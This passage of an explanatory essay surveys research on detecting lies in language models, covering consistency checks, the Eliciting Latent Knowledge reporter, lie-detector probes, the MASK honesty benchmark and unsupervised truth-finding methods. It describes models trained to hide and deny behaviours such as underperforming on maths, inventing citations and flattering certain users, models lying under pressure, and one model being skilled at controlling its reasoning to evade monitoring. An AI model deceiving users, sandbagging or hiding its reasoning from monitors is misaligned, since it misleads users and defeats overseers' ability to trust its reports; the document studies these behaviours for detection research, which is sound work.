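The answers are as consistent with one another as the beliefs are. Both columns satisfy the rules that steel things contain iron, that magnets attract steel things, and that a penny is not made of both steel and copper. A weighted MaxSAT solver would therefore change no labels in either column.

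The same is true of any false story that breaks none of the rules. Someone who knew what pennies are made of could expose the lie by adding that fact, but they wouldn't need a consistency test to catch it.

A dishonest model might still contradict itself by accident. If 5% of its answers failed to match its lie, 50 questions about pennies would catch at least one of them 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But models with no reason to lie also contradict themselves. Before any repair, for example, the model inside REFLEX broke 12% to 14% of the rules whose premises it affirmed. A conflict is evidence of lying only if lying models produce more conflicts than honest ones. To have an 80% chance of telling a conflict rate of 18% from a rate of 13%, a tester would need about 800 independent rules for each model. The tester would also need an honest version of the suspect model for comparison, which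 is usually not available.

### A reporter that repeats what people would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a theoretical form of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would still show a diamond, but the predictor may have to represent the theft internally to forecast that footage correctly.

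The owners want to know whether the diamond is there, so they train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter that honestly conveys what the predictor has computed would get every training case right, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that answer. The two give different answers only when the footage fools people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

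Suppose the owners ask the people-pleasing reporter for a proof. It affirms that the camera shows a diamond and that the camera shows what is in the vault, and concludes that the diamond is in the vault. In separate calls, it adds that nobody has moved the diamond and that the pedestal is not empty. These answers are consistent because people's beliefs about an ordinary vault are consistent. People also hold some contradictory beliefs, and a reporter that copied them might contradict itself. But a penalty for contradictions would favour a reporter that gave a consistent version of people's beliefs as much as it favoured an honest one.

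Such a reporter can arise without any plan to deceive, just by learning that answers people agree with earn a good score. The thought experiment doesn't show how often training would produce one.

### A belief that the model denies but acts on

To test for lying, researchers need models that say one thing and believe another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe 13 such models, which they trained at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. These are model organisms, meaning models deliberately given a known fault.

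Some of the models act on a hidden belief that the user is female. When a user asked one of them to translate a message about a trip to the bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée" and "contente", the forms a woman would use about herself, although the English message gave no hint of the writer's gender. In its written reasoning, the model explained that it used the feminine because the user was female. When a user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. Its reasoning for that reply included both the belief and the decision to deny it.

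A system like Entailer would probably accept the denial. It could support "the model does not know the user's gender" with the premises that the user has not mentioned their gender and that the model knows only what the user has told it. The second premise is false, but a model that denies the belief when asked directly would presumably affirm it too.

More yes-or-no questions might not help, because the model's false story is what an ordinary assistant would say about itself, so the model doesn't have to invent details or keep track of them.

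Comparing the denial with the translation reveals a conflict. One translation is weak evidence, because French forces a choice of gender and a model with no information about the user has to guess. But if an ordinary model chose the feminine 30% of the time, it would choose it in all of five translations only about 0.2% of the time. A system that collects only yes-or-no judgments would miss this pattern.

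### Checking that the models were lying

A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words without holding any belief about it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

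They built their own from two open models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote instructions that described it and said how to respond to direct questions about it. They collected the base model's reasoning and answers under these instructions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the results with the instructions removed. There were seven behaviours:

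- assuming that the user is female
- assuming that the user is male
- underperforming on maths questions in English
- inventing citations about AI safety
- subtly promoting itself over other models
- giving uncritical praise to users who seem to work at Anthropic
- dodging requests that could increase animal suffering

One of the 14 combinations of behaviour and base model did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

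The researchers discarded any response in which the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on reasoning text, so the reasoning could have been a habit too. They therefore also gave the gender and maths models new tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. The gender models acted as intended in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including a puzzle framed as part of a hedge-fund interview. These results are good evidence that the models were doing more than repeating a stock denial, although the new tasks did not cover the other four behaviours.

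### Four lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues tested four ways of detecting lies:

- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation, including the model's reasoning, and rates how likely it is that the model lied.
- **Apollo probe:** a classifier reads the model's internal activity while it answers. It learns from factual statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** the system asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and a classifier reads its internal activity at the word "yes" or "no".
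- **Unrelated questions:** the system asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and a classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

The first test of the detectors used lies that a prompt had asked for. Each model answered trivia questions under a neutral prompt, and the questions it got right were asked again under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The test covered 31 open models with two billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

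They then tried the detectors on the 13 trained models. Some questions were about the hidden behaviour, such as whether the model knew the user's gender. Others were about things the model was not hiding, such as whether it knew the user's hair colour.

The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The figures for prompted lies come from the same base models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer.

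| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | Ranking, prompted lies | Ranking, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models.

Even the best of the other three would be of limited use alone. Suppose a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 catches 35% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers. If 100 of 1,000 denials are lies, it flags 35 lies and 45 honest denials.

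Part of the drop comes from the researchers' choice of cutoff. They set it so that a detector flagged 1% of ordinary answers, but it suited the new questions poorly. The Apollo probe did little better than guessing at that cutoff, although it still ranked three out of four pairs correctly. Cutoffs can also distort published results. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the Apollo probe's original code, the share of lies it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73%.

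The cause of the remaining drop differs between detectors. The researchers gave ordinary models the gender instructions in a prompt, without the training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did poorly even then, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these prompted models, which suggests the training made the lies harder for it to detect.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a hidden goal". They think detectors could still contribute to an audit that also uses other evidence.

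### Proving what a liar believes

To score a lie detector, researchers have to know which statements are lies. That requires knowing what the model believes while it says the opposite, which is itself a kind of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that its makers already have some way of detecting.

Cooney and colleagues identified lies mainly by reading the model's reasoning, which favours a detector that also reads the reasoning. They acknowledge that this partly explains the judge's score of 0.82. A model that did not reveal its belief in its reasoning would not have been included in the test.

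The same limit applies to any test of whether inconsistency exposes lying models. A model that kept to its false story in every answer, task and line of reasoning would give researchers no behavioural evidence that it was lying, so they could not count how many such models go undetected.

It is also unclear whether such a model would be lying. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard requires a model to use its beliefs, so a model that never acts on the truth might believe the story. But the model might act on the truth only in rare circumstances that no tester has tried, such as when it believes it is unobserved.

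Cooney and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence for a hidden belief, none of them sufficient alone:

- **Behaviour:** the model states the belief or relies on it in some other setting. This doesn't guarantee that it holds the belief at the moment it lies, so researchers should look for the belief in several settings.
- **Internal activity:** tools for interpreting a model's internals find signs of the belief. These tools are not yet reliable enough to settle the matter.
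- **Origin:** the belief comes from a prompt or from training. A model will probably accept a plausible fact from its instructions, but it may not adopt an implausible one.

The check can also create the belief it is meant to detect. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does no harm, but including part of the answer might give the model a belief it didn't already have.

### The same question with and without pressure

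One way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a test of 1,500 examples, each of which pairs a neutral question with a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. For example, the neutral question might be whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths, and the pressure prompt might be a request for publicity implying that it does.

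The test works in three stages:

1. It puts the neutral question to the model three times. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, it adds two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
2. It gives the model the pressure prompt, and a separate model works out what claim, if any, the response makes.
3. If the claim differs from the belief, the response counts as a lie. If the two match, it counts as honest, even if both are false.

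This is close to the four-step argument, but it assumes more. The test compares answers from separate calls and assumes that the model answers the neutral questions honestly. A model that told the same lie under both conditions would therefore count as honest. If a model contradicted itself under neutral questioning, the test would treat it as having no belief and so could not classify it as lying.

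The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, so it counts evasive responses and cases where the model has no belief as honest. Suppose a model lies in 20% of cases, states its belief in 50%, and evades or has no belief in 30%. Its honesty score is 80%, but it lies in 29% of the cases where it has a belief and makes a clear claim.

In March 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. Larger models also answered the neutral questions more consistently, so there were more cases in which they had a belief and could be counted as lying.

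Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the test's result in 83.6% of the clear cases. Lies told under pressure are therefore often easy to expose. Cooney and colleagues' models had learned to deny the hidden behaviour when asked directly, so removing the pressure would not have exposed their lies.

Later models score much higher. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top honesty score is 96.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3%. Evasive responses and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of cases across models, so a score of 96% doesn't mean that a model stated its belief 96% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

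The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a lower honesty rate for Mythos 5.1 than for any Claude model since Mythos Preview. When the system prompt called for it, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it recognised the claims as false but went along with them, partly because it thought they would do little harm.

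In these cases, anyone who can read the reasoning can see that the model doesn't believe what it writes, but this may not remain true. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what their reasoning contains, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Keeping up a story in character

A model playing a role can easily give false answers that fit one story. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models short instructions to play one of 15 characters, such as "a staunch flat-earther" or a medieval physician. The instructions did not include the character's beliefs about the facts in question. The researchers asked roughly 100 yes-or-no questions per character, each in a separate conversation, and the models gave false answers that suited the character.

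The researchers kept only questions on which all three models stayed in character, so the results don't show how often models fail to do so. They do show that a model can apply a one-sentence description to many separate questions without seeing its earlier answers. A system that asked only these questions would collect a flat-earther's beliefs.

Whether a model's false answer is a lie depends on whether we go by the model's own beliefs or those of the character it is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's "default belief", which is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times in that role and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. They then counted any answer that contradicted the default belief as a lie, even if the model was only playing a part, because a false claim can do the same harm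 either way.

They collected 8,916 responses, half of them true and half false, and tested eight published kinds of probe on them. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had ranking scores between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true response came after an instruction to be a helpful assistant and every false one came after a character instruction, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction and ignoring the response.

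To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the same character instruction. The Did-You-Lie probe's ranking score fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the true answer as more suspicious than the false one.

One likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compared a true answer that broke the formatting instruction, "(13)", with a false one that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the true answer as the lie, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests too. A false answer given in character also follows instructions, so a probe with this flaw will tend to rate it as truthful.

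Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions required the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 whether or not the answers shared an instruction, and at least 0.90 on every model. This suggests that a probe can distinguish a false story from the truth using a model's internals, even while the model's answers stay in character. But the explanation is incomplete, because on Gemma 4 31B the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for obedience and two other distractions, yet only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

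### Detecting statements that a model believes are false

Better training data also helped with Cooney and colleagues' models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes but believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model states it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without it.

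They built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a knowing falsehood, and trained probes on up to about 153,000 of them. A reader could identify most of the falsehoods from the conversation or from well-known facts. This avoids much of the problem of proving what a liar believes, because labeling the examples doesn't require extracting a secret. The question is then whether the probes can also detect lies that a reader could not identify.

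The researchers tried the probes on the Qwen 3.6 versions of Cooney and colleagues' seven hidden behaviours and on one model organism of their own. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal. Its denial was a lie when it had that goal and honest when it did not. The researchers removed the reasoning before the probes read the model's internal activity.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score |
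|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 0.90 to 0.997 |
| Assuming the user is male | 0.83 |
| Assuming the user is female | 0.81 |
| Underperforming on maths | 0.63 |

The median for their most flexible probe was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the two probes in Cooney and colleagues' study. The results are only roughly comparable, because the researchers selected the answers differently. They kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning, so this test also leaves out models that hide their beliefs in their reasoning.

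A much simpler method also reached a median ranking score of 0.91. After each denial, the researchers asked a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities for a reply that admitted lying and one that did not. A model may deny lying whether or not it lied, yet give the admission a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer. Entailer already uses probabilities of this kind to score premises, so a similar system could look for this difference. But it would need honest denials from the same model for comparison, because the probability after a single denial can't by itself show whether the model lied.

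The poor result for maths could mean that the probe missed real lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect instead that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone only asks about it. When they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the ranking score rose to 0.93. Yet a monitor had flagged these denials as lies based on the reasoning before them. Cooney and colleagues also found that the maths models reasoned about underperforming on nearly all new maths questions. That reasoning could be a trained habit, or the belief could be active only when the model is doing maths or has just seen an example. Without a separate way to establish what the model believes, it is hard to tell whether the probe failed.

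The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves raises a similar problem. If the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, the model steers users who ask about computer chips towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies doing so. If the prompt identifies the user as a free customer, it behaves like the original model. With its cutoff set to allow 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs when it is serving free customers. A tester posing as a free customer would hear consistent denials and see no behaviour that contradicted them.

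## Consistent but false: methods that treat agreement as a sign of truth

A model can also be wrong without lying, and its mistakes can be as consistent with each other as the details of an invented story. Kassner and colleagues found a case in REFLEX, their system for removing contradictions from a model's answers. The question was which water reservoir can always provide fresh water: river deltas, mountain glaciers or tropical seas. The model was confident in two false statements, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water. It was less confident when it correctly rejected the claim that river deltas can always provide fresh water.

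The two false statements imply the claim the model rejected, so the three answers conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's confidence is 0.9 in the statement about deltas, 0.85 in the one about reservoirs and 0.6 in its rejection of the claim. The rule connecting them has a weight of 0.8.

| Change to the answers | Overturned answers | Broken rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
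| none | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| deltas can always provide fresh water | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| reservoirs can't always provide fresh water | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| a delta is not a reservoir | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| both premises become false | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

The solver picks the second row, which changes the only correct answer to a wrong one. The three answers now satisfy the rule they broke before, but all of them are wrong. A measure of consistency would record this as an improvement. The fully correct labelling is also consistent, but its penalty is almost three times as large as that of the labelling the solver chose.

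### When agreement is evidence

Agreement does sometimes point to the truth. Suppose two witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, either answer is equally likely beforehand, and each witness is right 80% of the time. If they answer independently, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

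0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

If the second witness copies the first, they always agree, and the chance that their shared answer is right stays at 0.80. If the second copies half the time and otherwise answers independently, the chance that an answer they agree on is right is about 0.86.

Answers from a single model fall somewhere between these cases. Some errors are nearly independent, such as those caused by odd wording. Others come from a misconception that affects every answer on a topic. For example, a model that treats a delta as a store of fresh water will get many questions about deltas wrong in the same way.

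Asking more questions doesn't overcome an error of this kind. Suppose a model has a misconception about one topic in ten and answers every question on those topics wrong. On other topics, each answer is independently right 90% of the time. A single answer is then right 81% of the time. If two answers that ought to agree do agree, the chance that they are right rises to 87%. If ten agree, it falls to 76%, because ten answers on a topic without a misconception would probably include a mistake, while answers based on a misconception always agree.

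REFLEX's results fit this explanation, since its repairs made the model's answers much more consistent but hardly more accurate. They don't prove it, because missing rules and badly chosen weights could have had the same effect.

### What philosophers have proved about coherence

Philosophers have had the same argument about people's beliefs. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard objection that a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still have nothing to do with the world, and that another set could fit together equally well and contradict the first.

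Laurence BonJour defended coherentism in 1985 by comparing beliefs to witnesses. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if there was no reason to trust any of them individually. C. I. Lewis, who had used the same comparison in 1946, thought that each report needed at least a little credibility of its own.

Michael Huemer and later Olsson showed that Lewis was right, given the usual definitions. If one report doesn't change the probability of a claim, the witness must be just as likely to make that report when the claim is false as when it is true. For independent witnesses, the probability of two such reports is the product of their separate probabilities, so the pair is also equally likely either way, and hearing both doesn't change the probability of the claim. Agreement can therefore only strengthen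 evidence that the individual reports already provide.

How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010) uses the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects. Suppose, with invented figures, that each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. One report naming Smith raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. If the witnesses choose all their names at random, two reports naming Smith leave the probability at 0.1.

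Roche argues on BonJour's behalf that a report counts as "without credibility" if it is as likely to be false as true. The reports of the first pair of witnesses meet that condition, and their agreement is still strong evidence. But a report that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.5 already carries a good deal of evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Roche's definition non-standard. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism.

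Later results are also a problem for people who side with Lewis. In 2003 Bovens and Hartmann asked whether a more coherent set of reports is always at least as likely to be true as a less coherent one, if the witnesses are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable. They found pairs of sets where one is more probable when the witnesses' reliability is low and the other is more probable when it is high. A measure of coherence that depends only on the content of the reports ranks the two sets the same way in both cases, so it must sometimes be wrong about which is more probable. In 2005 Olsson proved a similar result using two witnesses who say the same thing.

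Some philosophers reject the assumptions behind these proofs. Huemer, who helped start the attack on BonJour, now prefers a different definition of independence, and Paul Thagard doubts that probability theory is the right framework. Others accept the proofs and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, more coherent sets were usually more probable, for almost every established measure of coherence. Incoherence is also a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, regardless of how much support coherence provides.

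A capable model easily meets Lewis's condition, because its separate answers are usually much better than chance. Independence is harder to meet. The conflict about deltas showed that something was wrong, but the solver then had to identify the error using confidences from the same mistaken model.

### Looking for truth inside the model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) moved the search for consistency from a model's answers to its internal activity. They hoped to find what a model knows even when its output is false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, needs no correct answers for training. It relies on the idea that truth has a structure few other features share, because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

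The method starts with yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activity for both versions. It then subtracts the average activity of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions, so that the last word no longer gives them away. Finally, it trains a probe to turn the activity into a probability that the text is true. If p is the probability for the "yes" version and n the probability for the "no" version, the training minimises:

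loss = (p + n − 1)² + (the smaller of p and n)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second part rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method separates the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice of true group gave the higher accuracy, which requires known answers. They also suggest using statements joined with "and" to identify the true group without labels.

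Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The method was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models into answering wrongly by beginning the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were not much affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it apparently relied on something that the misleading examples did not disturb.

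### Why any feature can pass

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, so what it finds need not be knowledge. For example, suppose the probe outputs p = 1 and n = 0 if a question contains the letter z, and p = 0 and n = 1 if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero whatever the correct answers are.

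The proof shows that such probes can exist, but training may not find them. A simple probe may be unable to detect the letter z, and training may favour truth because it stands out more in the model's activity. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which features the probes would detect.

In one experiment, researchers tested whether probes on a language model called Chinchilla could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

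Real data seldom contains such an obvious distraction, but it does contain opinions. When the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and gave her a randomly chosen view of each review, the probes predicted Alice's view instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

A subtler test avoids that problem. Its prompt described a character, Alice, who sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always mislabeled texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt included examples of this but did not give her answer to the final question. Almost half the probes trained with Contrast-Consistent Search gave Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies, while the probes did well on other topics. Two simpler methods mostly gave the right topic.

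Alice's answers, which are consistent and usually correct but wrong on one subject, are a small example of the general problem. A model trained on the internet needs to represent what many groups of people believe to predict what they will write. Farquhar and colleagues expect these beliefs to pass any consistency test that the model's own knowledge would pass, so stricter tests would not solve the problem.

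They also compared the method with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data varies most and doesn't enforce consistency. The two made similar predictions, so much of the success of Contrast-Consistent Search seems to come from comparing the "yes" and "no" versions, and little from requiring their probabilities to add up to one.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove features like "Banana" before the search begins by grouping similar pairs of activations and adjusting each group separately. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this method on some of their own tests and concluded that it did not meaningfully change the difficulties they had found.

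### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for much more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole set of examples so that the model can predict each label from all the others. It uses a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, and gives each set of labels a score:

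score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The model assigns each label a probability, given the other examples and their labels. The setting α, which usually starts at 50, controls how much these probabilities count.

One of the paper's examples has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
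4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 | −21 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | −71 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −139 |

None of these sets contains a contradiction. The last scores badly because its labels follow no single idea, counting both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless. The set with 1 and 3 follows a single idea, but it is exactly the wrong one. That set scores lower than the correct set only because the model has learned from its training text what people usually mean by "harmless".

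Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, choosing the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It fixes any contradiction this creates, then keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from bad initial labels.

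Wen and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3.1 on the resulting labels to judge solutions to school maths problems, to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). In the table, the reference labels for the first two tasks are correct answers, and those for the third are one person's judgment of each pair.

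| Accuracy after training (%) | School maths | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search (probe only) | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

The method came within about a point of correct labels on two tasks and beat the human labels on the third. It also reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, while five human annotators got about 60%.

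The researchers also used it on a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label which of two replies was more helpful, harmless and honest. A chatbot trained with these labels matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels on average. The first chatbot scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and code, where the human labels were probably better.

Wen and colleagues tested the method's limits by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun and asking the model only which poem was better. The model's labels were no more accurate than guessing. They may have been coherent, but they reflected the model's own idea of a good poem, which had nothing to do with the sun.

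Another experiment is more troubling if the aim is to find truth. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the labels their method produced. They then used each set as examples in prompts, and the labels with random errors gave worse results. The researchers suspect that their method's labels worked better because they matched the model's understanding of the task. If so, the errors in those labels also fit that understanding, which makes them the hardest for a test of coherence to detect.

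*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason these methods can work. It defines coherence as the joint probability of all a model's answers, and it treats the pretrained model as the best available starting estimate of what is likely, because it has learned from the largest sample of data. On this account, the evidence comes from the training data, and making the answers agree uses more of it. Making the answers agree would also reinforce a misconception that is common in the training data.

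### Follow-up tests

The gains were easier to get than they had seemed. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested parts of the method alone. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model's accuracy within a point of what it reached with several correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca and school maths, they had the model label the examples directly, removed the contradictions and trained on the result. This nearly matched training on correct labels, without searching for labels that predict one another.

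They could not reproduce the full method's results. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels could not tell when to stop.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a possible leak in TruthfulQA. The rule against contradictions treated two answers to a question as compatible only if both were actually true or both false, so it contained information about the correct labels. If the model recognised one answer as plainly false, the rule could determine whether the others were true or false. This may have inflated the score of 90.9%.

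With over ten times as many examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to between 50% and 55%. The group did not test Internal Coherence Maximization at that size, since the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of examples.

In all these datasets, the feature that stands out most is truth, or whatever else the researchers wanted the model to find. Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which another feature stands out more, and used them to test Contrast-Consistent Search, principal component analysis and bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is a substitute for Internal Coherence Maximization that takes less compute. The model labels the data in rounds, using its labels from each round as examples in the next.

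In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. These methods seem more likely to mistake a feature for the truth when the feature is more important to the model.

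Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, all but one method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception combined many probes.

The methods were also overconfident. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed right answer, such as claims about what a government ought to do. The methods gave the opinions about as much confidence as the maths solutions.

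These failures would be hard to notice, because people need such methods most where nobody can supply correct labels, and without labels a coherent set of political judgments looks just like a coherent set of facts.

### Training on consequences, with and without trusted facts

Akyürek and colleagues used Deductive Closure Training to train Llama 2 on its own repaired beliefs. The method can also start from statements known to be true, so the two starting points can be compared.

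The researchers first prove that training on a model's own statements can improve it. The proof requires that the model's starting answers are usually right, and that seeing a correct answer to a related question makes the model sufficiently more likely to answer the new question correctly. Suppose at least 80% of the starting answers are right and the model answers a new question correctly 60% of the time. Seeing a correct related answer must then raise this to 75%. Even if a wrong related answer always led to a wrong result, the training would still produce the right answer at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, so accuracy would not fall.

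The proof covers a simplified version that leaves out the consistency check, so the guarantee comes from the assumption that most of the starting answers are true, not from consistency. For a topic like river deltas, where the model's related beliefs are mostly false, that assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

When the starting statements come from a trusted source, the method fixes them as true and discards anything it generates that conflicts with them. Akyürek and colleagues tried this with 20 labelled claims from CREAK:

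| Training statements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 trusted claims alone | 77.2 |
| Trusted claims and 40 related statements | 80.6 |
| Trusted claims and 14 related statements that passed a second check | 81.7 |
| 586 statements from the model, after repair | 83.5 |
| Both the trusted claims and the 586 statements | 84.9 |

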